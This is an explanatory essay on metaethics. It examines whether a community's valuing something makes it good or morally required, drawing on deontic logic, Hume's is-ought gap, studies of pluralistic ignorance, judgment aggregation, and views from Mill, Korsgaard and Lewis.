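# Does a community's valuing something make it morally required?

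## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

People often defend a demand by pointing to what their community values. A father tells his daughter that the family has always cared about education, so she has to go to university. A couple new to a town learn that everybody there loves the summer fair, so they had better help run it. In both cases, someone infers a duty from what a community values. People argue the same way about religion, national service, manners and marriage. Whether such arguments are any good is a question for ethics, and in particular for metaethics, the branch that studies what moral claims are and what could make them true.

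In a culture that loves cars, people might spend their weekends restoring them, write songs about them and talk about their first one for the rest of their lives. Almost nobody would think that a resident who takes the bus does anything wrong. The love is real and widely shared, but it doesn't seem to create a duty to own a car. Some other arguments from a community's values seem much stronger, and it is hard to say what they have that the car argument lacks.

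### Caring about a thing, its worth, and having to do it

To value something is to have a lasting attitude of caring about it, with the emotions and reasons for action that go with caring. People who value their front gardens, for example, are pleased when the roses do well and give up their Saturdays to weed. "People on this street care about their front gardens" is a report about a group, and a visitor who finds gardening tedious could still confirm it by watching and asking.

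"Front gardens are worth having" is an evaluation. Someone who says this is claiming that front gardens are valuable, meaning worth valuing, whether or not anyone values them. It is natural to support the claim with reasons such as shade, bees and the pleasure of people walking past. It is at least unclear whether the number of people who love gardens is also such a reason.

"You must keep up your front garden" states a requirement, also called an obligation or a duty. If the statement is true, neglecting the garden would be wrong, and the neighbours could fairly blame a resident who did so without an excuse.

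The noun "values" makes it easy to confuse a report of what people care about with an evaluation of what deserves their care. "Our values" can refer to either, and a speaker can switch from one to the other within a sentence.

Evaluations are also easy to confuse with requirements, since both sound like praise of the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) distinguishes them by whether they are open-ended. Ideals and virtues are, since a kind person could always be kinder, whereas requirements have fairly definite conditions of fulfilment, such as repaying a debt.

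In *The Right and the Morally Good*, Crisp reprints and comments on W. D. Ross's argument that "right", in the sense of "ought to be done", cannot mean "morally good". We can speak of a morally good man, but "a man who ought to be done" is nonsense. Ross also holds that someone who pays a debt purely from fear of the courts does what he ought to do, though he deserves no moral credit for his motive. Crisp doubts that the meanings of words settle much, and thinks it is better to ask what we have most reason to do. That is fair, but the debtor example still shows that an act can be required without being admirable.

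### Required, optional, and more than required

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with words like "must" and "may", defines most of its vocabulary in terms of obligation. O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", and ¬ means "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of borrowing a friend's car that you have to return by noon, with as much charge in the battery as it had when you took it.

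| Term | Definition | With the borrowed car |
|---|---|---|
| Required | O(p): it would be wrong not to do it | Returning it by noon |
| Forbidden | O(¬p): you are required not to do it | Keeping it until evening |
| Permissible | ¬O(¬p): you are not required to refrain | Returning it at eleven |
| Optional | Neither required nor forbidden | Returning it fully charged |
| Supererogatory | Morally good to do, not wrong to leave undone | Buying your friend dinner as well |

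An act can be optional without being indifferent, though people often confuse the two. The dinner, for example, is both optional and generous. Likewise, someone can deny that the residents must keep up their gardens without denying that gardens matter.

"Supererogatory" comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. The British philosopher J. O. Urmson revived the topic in 1958 with the example of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. The act is admirable, but nobody could have demanded it, so it did not fit the old division of acts into required, indifferent and forbidden. Some definitions describe a supererogatory act as "good to do, but not bad not to do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that too weak, because the omission may well lead to something bad, as when no one covers the grenade and people die. The definition in the table is therefore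 based on whether the omission is wrong.

Not everyone accepts that an act can be good without being required. Luther and Calvin held that no human being, not even a saint, does everything duty requires, let alone more. Anyone who agrees with them can go directly from "this is good" to "you must do it", so it matters whether they were right.

"Must" can also express either an obligation that other considerations can outweigh or one that settles what to do. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then coming upon a serious accident. He should stop and help because the accident counts for more, but the promise still counts in favour of going. Ross called such considerations "prima facie duties". He apologised for the label because it suggests a mere appearance of duty, whereas he meant something objectively present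 in the situation. Many philosophers now follow Shelly Kagan in preferring the term "pro tanto". A pro tanto obligation is a real obligation that stronger considerations can outweigh.

This affects what it takes to refute the community argument. Pro tanto obligations often conflict, so a defender can concede that the daughter may skip university to nurse a sick parent and still maintain that her family's values gave her an obligation to go, which her parent's illness outweighed. A counterexample that includes a rival duty therefore doesn't refute the argument. A successful one needs a person who has no weighty reason against pursuing what the community values, yet does nothing wrong by not pursuing it. The bus rider is useful because she doesn't need an excuse.

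### What makes a thing so, and what only shows it

Suppose a village has avoided a well for generations. The avoidance is good evidence that the water is bad, but arsenic is what makes it bad. Philosophers say that the arsenic *grounds* the badness, because to ground a fact is to be what makes it so. One fact can accompany another, or be an excellent sign of it, without grounding it.

Grounding also differs from causing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014), the leading example is a group of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. A dispute over pay and benefits caused the strike, while the picketing is what their being on strike consists in that day. A full ground is sufficient without anything added. Picketing is only a partial ground, because strangers who don't work for the company could picket at the same gate without being on strike.

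"Our community values it" can play at least three parts in an argument. It may be evidence, since people who have lived by a practice for centuries may have noticed something good about it. It may be a partial ground of a duty. If villagers love an old oak and would grieve for it, their love is part of what makes felling it for fun wrong, along with a general duty not to hurt people needlessly. Or it may be the whole ground, so that the valuing alone creates the duty. The argument "we value it, so you must" depends on this last and strongest reading. If the valuing is only evidence, the duty rests on whatever the community noticed, which an outsider could check directly.

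Plato raised the same issue about the gods in the *Euthyphro*: are pious people pious because the gods love them, or do the gods love them because they are pious? Later writers put it in terms of God's commands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, if God commands what is right because God knows what is right, then the standards exist independently of the commands, and the commands cannot explain them. The same problem arises if we replace God with a community, except that nobody thinks a community has perfect knowledge.

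### Four theses inside one sentence

"We value it, so you must" packs several claims together, and they need separate names:

- The goodness thesis: a community's valuing X makes X good.
- The members thesis: a community's valuing X makes X required of its members.
- The everyone thesis: a community's valuing X makes X required of everyone, members or not.
- The moral-valuing thesis: only moral valuing (caring about something as a matter of right and wrong, as opposed to loving football or cheese) makes anything required.

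Someone can accept one of these theses and reject another without contradiction. Suppose that a community's love always confers worth on what it loves. Then a town that loves its amateur orchestra has an orchestra worth having, but it may still be true that nobody in town has to take up the violin. In that case the goodness thesis holds without the members thesis. Conversely, an officer in a regiment devoted to its mascot, a goat, might believe that loyalty obliges every soldier in the regiment to salute the goat, yet admit that saluting goats has no value.

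The members thesis can likewise be true while the everyone thesis is false. A fast that a congregation treasures might bind its members but not their neighbors. The reverse is impossible, since whatever binds everyone also binds the members. But the everyone thesis doesn't depend on the goodness thesis. Perhaps all hikers must keep off a hill that one people hold sacred, even if there is nothing special about the hill itself.

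The moral-valuing thesis, by contrast, is a restriction on which kinds of valuing can create a requirement: only moral valuing can. It leaves open whether moral valuing ever does, so someone who thinks no valuing creates a requirement can trivially accept it. Someone who thinks a town's passion for football obliges its young men to play must reject it, but can still accept the members thesis. The moral-valuing thesis is most useful to moral relativists, who hold that what is right or wrong for a person depends on the moral code of a group.

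### Hume's point and the missing premise

In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that moral writers begin with statements about what is the case, such as claims about God or human affairs, and then suddenly put an "ought" in every sentence. Hume said that this word "expresses some new relation or affirmation", so the writer must explain how it could follow from statements of an entirely different sort. On the usual reading, plain facts entail an evaluation or a requirement only when combined with at least one evaluative premise. People miss this because the extra premise is often too obvious to mention. Someone who infers from "he is in pain" that something bad is happening has assumed that pain is bad.

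"Our community values cars" is a plain fact about some people. "You must own a car" is an "ought". Something has to join them.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior produced an awkward counterexample to the rule that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." If that conclusion counts as moral, we have derived an "ought" from an "is". If it doesn't, we can combine it with the factual premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England and conclude, again from non-moral premises, that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), describes how Russell repaired the rule and proved the repaired version. Roughly, descriptive premises entail a conclusion containing "ought" only if the conclusion would remain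 true however one changed the facts about what ought to be. Prior's first inference meets this condition, harmlessly, since it gives no one any guidance about New Zealanders, but "You must own a car" plainly does not.

Hume's rule shows only that the bare argument is incomplete. It doesn't show that moral claims are mere opinion. Pigden points out that nobody can deduce the future from the past by logic alone either, and nobody concludes from this that there are no truths about the future. The rule also doesn't show that a community's values never create duties.

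A definition can complete some arguments that are incomplete as a matter of pure logic. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is one, and the definition of "bachelor" completes it. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, calls such a definition a bridge principle and argues that Hume himself relied on one, because Hume defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. Hume thus tied morality to human feelings more closely than most, which makes him a less convenient ally against the community argument than people suppose. Pigden objects that Hume's definition isn't true by the meaning of the words, since an informed and impartial spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. The same objection applies to defining "required" as "valued by the community", because a person can understand both phrases and still wonder whether the community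 is wrong.

A subtler proposal derives an "ought" from rules. When one chess player puts another in check, it follows that the other ought to get out of check. The American philosopher John Searle argued similarly that if someone has promised to pay five dollars, it follows that they ought to pay it. Pigden replies that what follows is only an "ought according to the rules of chess", or according to the rules of promising, and uses a duel to show how this differs from a moral "ought". The Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against English liberties and would not apologise, so Wellington challenged him. The gentlemen's code now required Winchilsea to fight or apologise. The radical writer William Godwin understood that code as well as any duellist, but had declared that he would refuse a challenge because accepting one meant taking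 part in deliberate murder. His position was coherent. So everyone can agree that a group's rule demands something while the question of whether it is morally required remains open.

Searle answered that obligations require consent, and that Winchilsea never consented to the challenge. Pigden thinks this is a convenient fiction, since people throughout history have believed they were born with obligations to parents and princes. Even if Searle is right, his answer works only for arguments addressed to people who have consented, and the newcomers asked to help with the summer fair may not have consented to anything.

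What the argument needs, then, is an openly moral premise, a *linking principle*. With one in place the car argument looks like this:

1. Our community values cars.
2. If a community values a kind of thing, each member must own one.
3. So you, as a member, must own a car.

The argument is now valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the middle line. Because that line is general, we can test it on other cases. A principle that a speaker uses to get help with the fair must also give acceptable results for cars and for duels. If it doesn't, the speaker can narrow it, for instance by counting only conventions that are just or reasonable, but then the requirement depends partly on whether the convention is just or reasonable, and not only on the community's valuing it.

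One might try to avoid a linking principle by claiming that valuing grounds requirements, meaning that it makes things required, even though no one can deduce the requirement. Maguire rejects this in *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics*, holding that non-ethical facts alone never fully ground an ethical fact. His thesis is stronger than the logical one and more open to dispute. But even those who reject it have to state which sorts of valuing ground which requirements, and for whom, and we can test that statement in the same ways as a linking principle.

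The first question is whether the community values the thing. A speaker can be wrong about that, and if so the argument fails. The next questions are whether being valued makes the thing good, and whether a good thing of that sort is something people must do or own. If the answers are no, a narrower form of the argument, which counts only the community's moral code, may still hold. The report then considers other facts that might bind members, such as a promise or a share in some common undertaking, and finally what visitors, outsiders and dissenters owe under commitments they never made.

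## Finding out whether a community values something

It is easiest to see what would make "our community values cars" true by starting with one person.

### One person's valuing

According to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, someone who values a thing for its own sake meets four conditions. She believes that the thing is good or worthy. She is prone to emotions about it, depending on how things go. She feels that those emotions are merited. And she tends to treat facts about the thing as reasons when deciding what to do. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates the conditions with an operagoer who is ecstatic at the finale of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather stops a performance. She isn't embarrassed to have been so moved, and she gives opera some priority when she plans her time.

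Kubala argues that the first condition is unnecessary because people can value things they don't believe to be valuable. Philosophers already widely accept that people can believe a thing valuable without valuing it, since nobody can care about everything they judge to be good. Plenty of people would agree that the Icelandic sagas are valuable, for example, but have never wanted to read one.

His example is Rafael, who thinks that professional sport overpays its athletes, stirs up pointless rivalries and wastes everyone's time. He then lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He isn't ashamed of this. At first he may not have noticed that he now values football. But suppose a friend points it out and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit,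 and Rafael still says no. He then meets the last three conditions but not the first.

Someone defending Scheffler could say that Rafael values the buzz of the tournament rather than football, and that he does think the buzz is good because it brings people together. Kubala answers that we can watch what Rafael does afterwards. If he is still following matches in November, he values football. The defender could also say that Rafael must have a hidden belief that football is worthwhile. Kubala replies that the only evidence for this belief is Rafael's feelings and behaviour, so those come first in explaining what valuing is, and the belief adds little.

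The dispute is partly about how strictly to use the word "value", and Scheffler could insist that Rafael is merely fond of football. For the community argument, though, Kubala's looser sense is safer to assume, because it is what people usually mean when they say that a town values its football club. In that sense, "we value this" does not show that we think it is good, so anyone who wants to use a community's valuing as evidence of a thing's worth has to ask the members separately whether they think it is good.

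Scheffler's account combines several mental states, while other philosophers use only one. Rossi et al. sort the common accounts into those that identify valuing with desire, with believing a thing valuable, with caring about it, or with some mixture. In the simple version of the desire account, to value a thing is to want it, which awkwardly implies that a smoker who hates his habit values cigarettes. In the other version, the relevant desire is second-order, a desire about one's own desires, so the smoker doesn't value cigarettes because he wishes he didn't want to smoke. Rossi et al. reject all four kinds of account and identify valuing with having a sentiment towards a thing, so that there are as many ways of valuing as there are kinds of sentiment. If they are right, "our community values its old cars" leaves out something important, since its members might revere the cars, be fond of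 them, or take pride in them, and these are quite different attitudes.

### Wanting, using and being used to

Most of these accounts agree that valuing is more than wanting. A craving for chips ends once you eat them, but someone who values a friendship still cares about it when she wants nothing in particular from it.

Using a thing is also different from valuing it, and Kubala offers a test for telling them apart. If we value something only as a means, we would feel no loss in giving it up when we could get the same benefits another way. He applies the test to a trashy television show. A viewer might watch it to relax and admit that other shows would relax him more, yet he would still be upset if the network cancelled it. He values the show itself, although he can't name anything good about it.

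One test of whether a community values something is whether people keep it once they no longer need it. Imagine a suburb where nine in ten households own a car because the nearest shop is four miles away and there is no bus. Counting cars there wouldn't show whether residents value them or just need them. Now suppose the council builds a tram that is cheaper and just as quick. If most residents sell their cars and never think about them again, they were only using them for transport. If they valued the cars themselves, they would take the tram to work but keep their cars.

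Being used to something can look like valuing it, because people mind when familiar things change. Someone who has always driven on the left feels uneasy driving on the right. But the unease wears off in a fortnight, and he wouldn't give up a Saturday to defend driving on the left. So ownership figures, sales and long habit are weak evidence of valuing. It is more useful to know what people do when keeping the thing means giving something up, or when they could easily replace it.

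### Most of the members, or the group as a body

"The community values cars" could mean that most of its members do, or that the community, as a single body, holds a view about cars. Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, explains in *Collective Wisdom* that a group can hold a view in the second sense only if it has some organisation that produces collective judgements, such as a voting procedure. A central bank's monetary policy committee is organised in this way, but a random crowd of pedestrians in a town centre is not.

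The two readings can come apart in either direction. A university whose governing council has voted to put teaching first may employ lecturers who would all rather be doing research. The pedestrians might every one of them love dogs, without there being any view about dogs that the crowd holds. (Margaret Gilbert's joint commitments, which people make together as one body, would be a further way for a group to hold a value.)

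Most of the communities that people appeal to are less organized than a committee but more organized than a crowd. A congregation may have a synod that can speak for it, but a street, a generation or a car-loving culture has no such body. When someone says that a group like these values something, the claim has to be about its members' attitudes, so it is fair to ask how many members share them.

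### How many members, and which ones

A community can value something even if some of its members don't. Shelly Kagan discusses a similar problem in *Relativism*, a chapter about moral relativism, which needs a way to identify a given society's moral code. He compares moral codes to grammar. Mexican Spanish has rules because Mexican speakers largely agree about them, even if many couldn't state the rules and some would dispute a detail. Similarly, he suggests, a code can be "sufficiently dominant" in a society without everybody accepting it. Where there is too little agreement on a question, the relativist might say that it has no moral answer in that society, or that whatever the code doesn't forbid is permissible.

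The comparison shows that there can be a fact about a group without an exact threshold, just as some men are bald although no particular number of hairs marks the boundary. A village values its summer fair if 95 per cent of people there love it, and doesn't if only 5 per cent do. But the comparison is limited, because speakers of a language have to converge to understand each other, which keeps most of them close to the same rules. Nothing similar makes people converge on loving cars. Attitudes to cars might easily split 55 to 45, and might range from mild liking to obsession, so "we value cars" would tell a listener very little.

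The missing threshold is a bigger problem for someone who thinks the valuing creates a duty. If the duty to own a car begins once enough people love cars, then in some cases a few people losing interest would release everyone else from it. A defender could reasonably reply that the duty strengthens gradually as support grows. But this gives up the simple claim that you must own a car because the community values cars, and leaves only a weak duty that varies with the level of support.

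Totals can also conceal differences between subgroups. Suppose a town has equal numbers of men and women, and 80 per cent of the men love cars but only 30 per cent of the women do. Then 55 per cent of the residents love cars, so most people in the town do, but most women there don't. The percentages don't settle which fact should count when someone tells a woman in the town what "we" value. Counting everyone equally is the natural default, but it isn't neutral if the people who are harmed are mostly on one side, as when a village "values" a hunt that tramples the tenants' hedges.

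A speaker can also shift the boundary of the group in the middle of an argument. In "we love cars here, so you should have one", the "we" may be the forty members of the motor club, while the "you" is anyone with an address in town. The premise is true of the club and the conclusion concerns the residents. To be valid, the argument needs the same group in both places, and for the whole town the premise may be false. (Someone who belongs to several groups with different moral codes raises a separate problem for relativists.)

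### When a group is wrong about itself

Asking a community's members what people there care about can give the wrong answer, because they can all be mistaken in the same direction. Social psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where members of a group systematically misjudge one another's attitudes. For example, nobody raises a hand when a teacher asks for questions after a baffling lecture. Each student is silent out of embarrassment but takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood.

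The best-known research on how people misjudge their own community's attitudes is by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who in 1993 published four studies of attitudes to drinking at Princeton University. According to Wardwell's *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (1999), most older students there belonged to eating clubs, which served free alcohol from Thursday to Saturday. Prentice and Miller asked students how comfortable they were with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and how comfortable the average undergraduate was. On average, students rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average undergraduate. In a representative group that can't be right, because the average of the students' own ratings is the average student's comfort. They also thought other students' opinions were more alike than they were.

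The gap remained in a second study, which was designed to check whether people had rated the average student higher only because that question came second, or because "the average student" was too vague. Half the students in this study answered the questions in the opposite order, and the comparison was with their friends instead.

The other two studies looked at consequences. Prentice and Miller questioned second-year students in September and again about eight weeks later. In that time the men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. The last study took place after a campus banned beer kegs. Students thought others disliked the ban more than they did, and those who felt out of step were less willing to collect signatures against it. They also felt more distant from the university, judging by whether they expected to attend reunions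 or give money.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, describe an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz in which students misjudged their campus's views on drinking. Students chose from five statements the one closest to their own view, and then the one closest to the general view on campus. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, to the effect that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent chose one of those two as the campus view.

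Students may play down their enthusiasm for drinking when a researcher asks, in which case the group would know itself better than these numbers suggest. An experiment by Schroeder and Prentice provides some evidence on this. They randomly assigned 452 first-year students to a discussion of either the data on how students misjudge each other or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the students who had heard about the misjudgement reported drinking significantly less than the others, as one would expect if a mistaken belief about other people had been keeping the drinking up. However, the outcome was again self-reported, so it doesn't entirely remove the worry.

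Groups make such mistakes partly because some members are more visible than others. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review by Dale Miller, describes a 1972 study at Vassar College that found students overestimating how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students were also the most vocal. In a vegetarian college dormitory, one very conspicuous member had a similar effect on residents' beliefs about support for strict eating rules. The same could easily happen in the car-loving culture, since enthusiasts hold rallies and write to the newspaper, and people who don't much care about cars have no reason to.

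People also project their own attitudes onto others, an error psychologists call the false consensus effect. A car lover will tend to overestimate how many of his neighbours love cars. Both errors can occur at once, as *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) found. Every demographic group underestimated public support by at least 20 per cent, but very conservative respondents were 33 per cent too low and very liberal ones 22 per cent, so each group leaned towards its own view. Education made little difference, since people with doctorates were 27 per cent too low and people who had finished twelve years of school without a diploma were 28 per cent too low.

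The answer also depends on who is asked. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a 2026 study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, found high acceptance among pupils, university students and teachers. Among secondary school pupils, the share who accepted tattooed teachers was about 70 percentage points higher than the share who thought teachers accepted them. Among practising teachers, the same gap was about 12 points. Asking the pupils what teachers accept would therefore have given a badly wrong answer.

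Researchers can find out what a community values by privately asking people what they value themselves and, as a separate question, what they think everyone else values. According to Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a site where psychology students publish campus surveys, the average answer to the first question is the actual norm, provided that the sample represents the group, and the average answer to the second is the perceived norm. A significant difference between them is pluralistic ignorance. For the community argument, only the actual norm bears on whether people value the thing. Social pressure is not a substitute for it, because a first-year at Princeton could feel real pressure to drink and easily conclude, wrongly, that most students were enthusiastic about drinking.

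### When majorities don't add up

Suppose that a perfect survey has removed all these errors. There is still a difficulty in moving from what members think to what "the community holds", and it arises as soon as the community's views include more than one claim. Take three claims about cars:

- P: Cars are valuable.
- Q: Everyone must own whatever is valuable in this way.
- R: Everyone must own a car.

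Suppose that anyone who accepts both P and Q is committed to R, and that nobody has any other reason to accept R. A town has three blocs of equal size, and they answer as follows.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | yes | yes | yes |
| Admirers | yes | no | no |
| Sceptics | no | yes | no |
| Share saying yes | two thirds | two thirds | one third |

Each bloc's beliefs are consistent. The admirers love cars but don't think anyone has to own what is valuable in this way. The sceptics think people do have to own such things, but think cars aren't valuable. Yet if "the community holds" means "most members believe", then the community holds P and Q but rejects the claim that follows from them.

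List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take the pattern from a legal case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two judges think there was a contract and two think his conduct would have breached it, but only one thinks both, so a majority finds him not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. With more premises, a group can even reject the conclusion unanimously. In another of their cases, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, and they agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. A two-to-one majority accepts each point, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

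If a share *p* of the group accepts one premise and a share *q* accepts another, the share that accepts both is at least *p* + *q* − 1. When two thirds accept each premise, as in the table, this guarantees only that one third accept both. A majority is guaranteed to accept both only if *p* and *q* add up to more than one and a half, for example when more than three quarters accept each premise. With three premises, a majority is guaranteed to accept all of them if more than five sixths accept each.

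A group might give every member's vote equal weight and settle each claim by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that claim. List and Pettit proved that no procedure of this kind can always turn members' consistent views into a complete and consistent collective view. So a group can follow the majority on every claim and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

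A court has some way of choosing whether to vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, or to vote only on the outcome. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that even the ideal of a group that debates its reasons before deciding is ambiguous between the two methods. In the town, the first method yields a duty to own a car and the second yields none. A group can also keep rejecting R and give up one of the premises, as individuals often do when they dislike what their beliefs imply. But a car-loving culture has no agreed method, so there is no fact about which of these it has done.

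This undermines a common way of making the community argument. Someone might say, "We all know what cars mean to this town, and we've always believed in owning the things that matter. So by our own values, everyone should have a car." A majority may accept each premise while two thirds of the town reject the conclusion. An admirer of cars can reply that she has never accepted that people must own whatever matters in this way, and that most of her neighbours don't think everyone must own a car either.

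## Asking whether being valued makes a thing valuable

Suppose we know from a careful survey that a town values its cars. According to the goodness thesis, the town's valuing them makes them good. Something like this is clearly true of a few things, most obviously money.

### Money and fashion

A banknote is worth something because people will accept it. If everyone stopped accepting it, it would lose its value, which could not continue without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* contrasts what a diamond is made of with what it is worth. The diamond is carbon whatever anyone thinks, and we could all be wrong about that. But if it is worth $1,000 and we all came to think it was worth more, it would be worth more.

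Fashion is similar. One person can be wrong about which hat is in fashion, but the whole fashionable crowd can't be, because a hat is in fashion when they wear and admire it.

The worth of money and of fashionable things consists in how people treat them and expect others to treat them. Nobody even has to care about money itself. Every shopkeeper in the country might think paper money absurd, and the notes would still work as long as each expected the next person to accept them. But having this kind of worth doesn't settle whether a thing is valuable in other ways. People can agree on the price of a diamond and still wonder whether diamonds are worth wanting, and a whole town can be wrong about whether its fashionable shoes are bad for the feet.

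So for any claim that a community's valuing makes something good, it is useful to ask whether the whole community could be mistaken. The town can be wrong about which old cars are safe, and presumably about which are beautiful, but not about which are sought after there.

In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) calls things "conventional goods" if their value derives at least partly from many people valuing them. His example is that flowers are appropriate for a birthday because other people think they are. But nobody thinks that lilies are beautiful because other people like them. Raz adds that few goods are entirely conventional, since flowers would make poor presents if they smelled of drains.

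Valuing a thing can also improve it by ordinary means. People who love old cars learn to weld, so their cars run better. But an indifferent mechanic who welded just as well would produce an equally good car.

### Socrates' question, put to a community

In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro defines piety as what all the gods love, but then admits to Socrates that they love it because it is pious, so their love can't be what makes it pious. We can likewise ask whether the people of a town value cars because cars are good, or whether cars are good because people there value them. Most people would say they love their cars for the freedom, the engineering or the look of a long bonnet. If those features make cars worth loving, the love is a response to a value that was already there. If people have no reason for their love, it is hard to see why it should count as a reason for anyone else.

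A defender of dependence can reply that the residents may love an engine for its roar, but that perhaps nothing is good about a roar until somebody loves it. So being able to give reasons for valuing something doesn't prove that its value came first. We need to know whether those reasons would still count in the thing's favor if nobody cared about it.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, explains the two answers with a distinction from J. L. Austin's work on what people do by speaking. When an umpire watching the ball shouts "Out!", the call is supposed to fit the facts. When a boss shouts "Out!" at an employee, the employee is out because the boss said so. According to the goodness thesis, a community's valuing something works like the boss's shout and makes the thing valuable.

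Langton also describes a mixed answer that appeals to many people, on which I love something because it is good, and it is good because we all love it. Each person can then be right or wrong about what is good, which makes goodness look objective. But the group as a whole has no standard outside itself, so if a majority came to love cruelty, cruelty would be good.

### Mill's step from desired to desirable

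John Stuart Mill seems to derive value from valuing in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argues that happiness is good. His "proof" runs roughly as follows:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it.
2. Likewise, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
3. Each person desires his or her own happiness.
4. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.

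G. E. Moore made the standard objection in 1903. "Visible" means "able to be seen", so seeing a thing proves that it is visible. But "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. If "desirable" only meant "able to be desired", step 2 would be true, but nothing would follow from it about what is good.

Mill's defenders reply that he wrote "evidence" in step 2 and had already warned that claims about ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense. On their reading, desire is evidence of goodness roughly as eyesight is evidence of the visible world. It can mislead us, but we would have nothing to go on without it. This is a reasonable defense of Mill, but it gives up the claim that the goodness thesis needs, which is that a thing's being good consists in people's desiring it. If desire is only evidence of goodness, other evidence can outweigh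 it.

The last step causes trouble for groups in particular. Mill explained in an 1868 letter that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, the sum of them must be a good. That may work for happiness, but it doesn't work for everything that people value individually. Each driver may be better off with a car, for example, while the town is worse off with all of them on the road at once.

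### Whether choosing a thing makes it good

A more ambitious defence comes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who developed it from Kant. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the thought that things are important because they are important to us. Take someone who spends her evenings collecting stamps. The argument goes like this:

1. In choosing to collect stamps for a reason, she takes collecting them to be good.
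2. Stamps would not matter if nobody cared about them.
3. So she is treating her own rational choice as what makes collecting them good.
4. A power that makes other things good must itself be valuable, so she has to regard herself, as someone who has it, as valuable.
5. Other people have the same power, so she has to regard them as valuable too.

Langton doubts nearly every step of the argument. The collector could think her choice rational without thinking that stamps are good, or think that stamps are good without thinking that she made them good. The fourth step looks especially weak, because the source of a good thing needn't be good, as when chicken manure produces fine roses.

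Donald Regan, in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002), attacks the third step. When we choose for reasons, we are trying to find out which option is better. If no option is better than any other until we have chosen, nothing guides the choice, and it is unclear why an unguided choice should make anything good. Korsgaard's followers can answer that human needs and interests guide it. But then satisfying a need seems to have been good already, and we recognised this when we chose.

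Langton's most serious objection concerns Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in the 1790s after a love affair ended. Nothing attracted her any more, and she thought herself superfluous. If happiness is good only because people choose it, happiness was not good for Maria, who no longer wanted it. Korsgaard came to believe that we confer value even on ourselves, which seems to mean that Maria, who had stopped valuing herself, had no value. Korsgaard accepts something close to this, though she calls it paradoxical. She could add that the fifth step still committed Maria's friends to valuing her. Langton's view that Maria mattered whether or not she or anyone else could see it is simpler and more plausible.

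Korsgaard has continued to work on the argument, and *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) re-examines it. But even if it succeeds, it gives communities no special power to confer value, because each person's rational choice confers value equally. If thousands of people in a town love cars and one woman loves walking, her walks are good on the same terms as their drives.

In *The Constitution of Value*, McGinn gives a short argument against any view on which all value comes from valuing. He asks whether the act of valuing is valuable. If it isn't, he thinks, it is hard to see how it could give value to anything else. If it is, then on such a view it must get its value from a further act of valuing, which must get its value from another, and so on without end. McGinn concludes that some things, such as pleasure, are valuable whether or not anyone regards them as valuable.

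The second half of the argument is sound, but the first half assumes that only something valuable can confer value, and money is a counterexample. Shopkeepers' willingness to take banknotes gives the notes their worth, but that willingness isn't itself worth anything in pounds. So someone who thinks that valuing is a brute fact about people, neither good nor bad, can avoid the regress. Korsgaard can't avoid it so easily, because her fourth step relies on the same assumption. Her later view that we confer value on ourselves is a way to end the regress, but it faces Langton's objection about Maria.

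### What people would value if they knew more

A community's actual attitudes may come from ignorance, so perhaps whether a thing is good depends on what people would value if they understood it properly. David Lewis proposed a theory of this kind in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means with the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To judge life beside a motorway, for example, we would have to imagine it as vividly and completely as we can, not just read about it.

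Lewis's theory explains how a whole town could be wrong about cars. The residents may never have imagined what their streets are like for a child with asthma, and might value cars less if they did. The town's actual love of cars then matters only as evidence of what the residents would value if they understood more fully.

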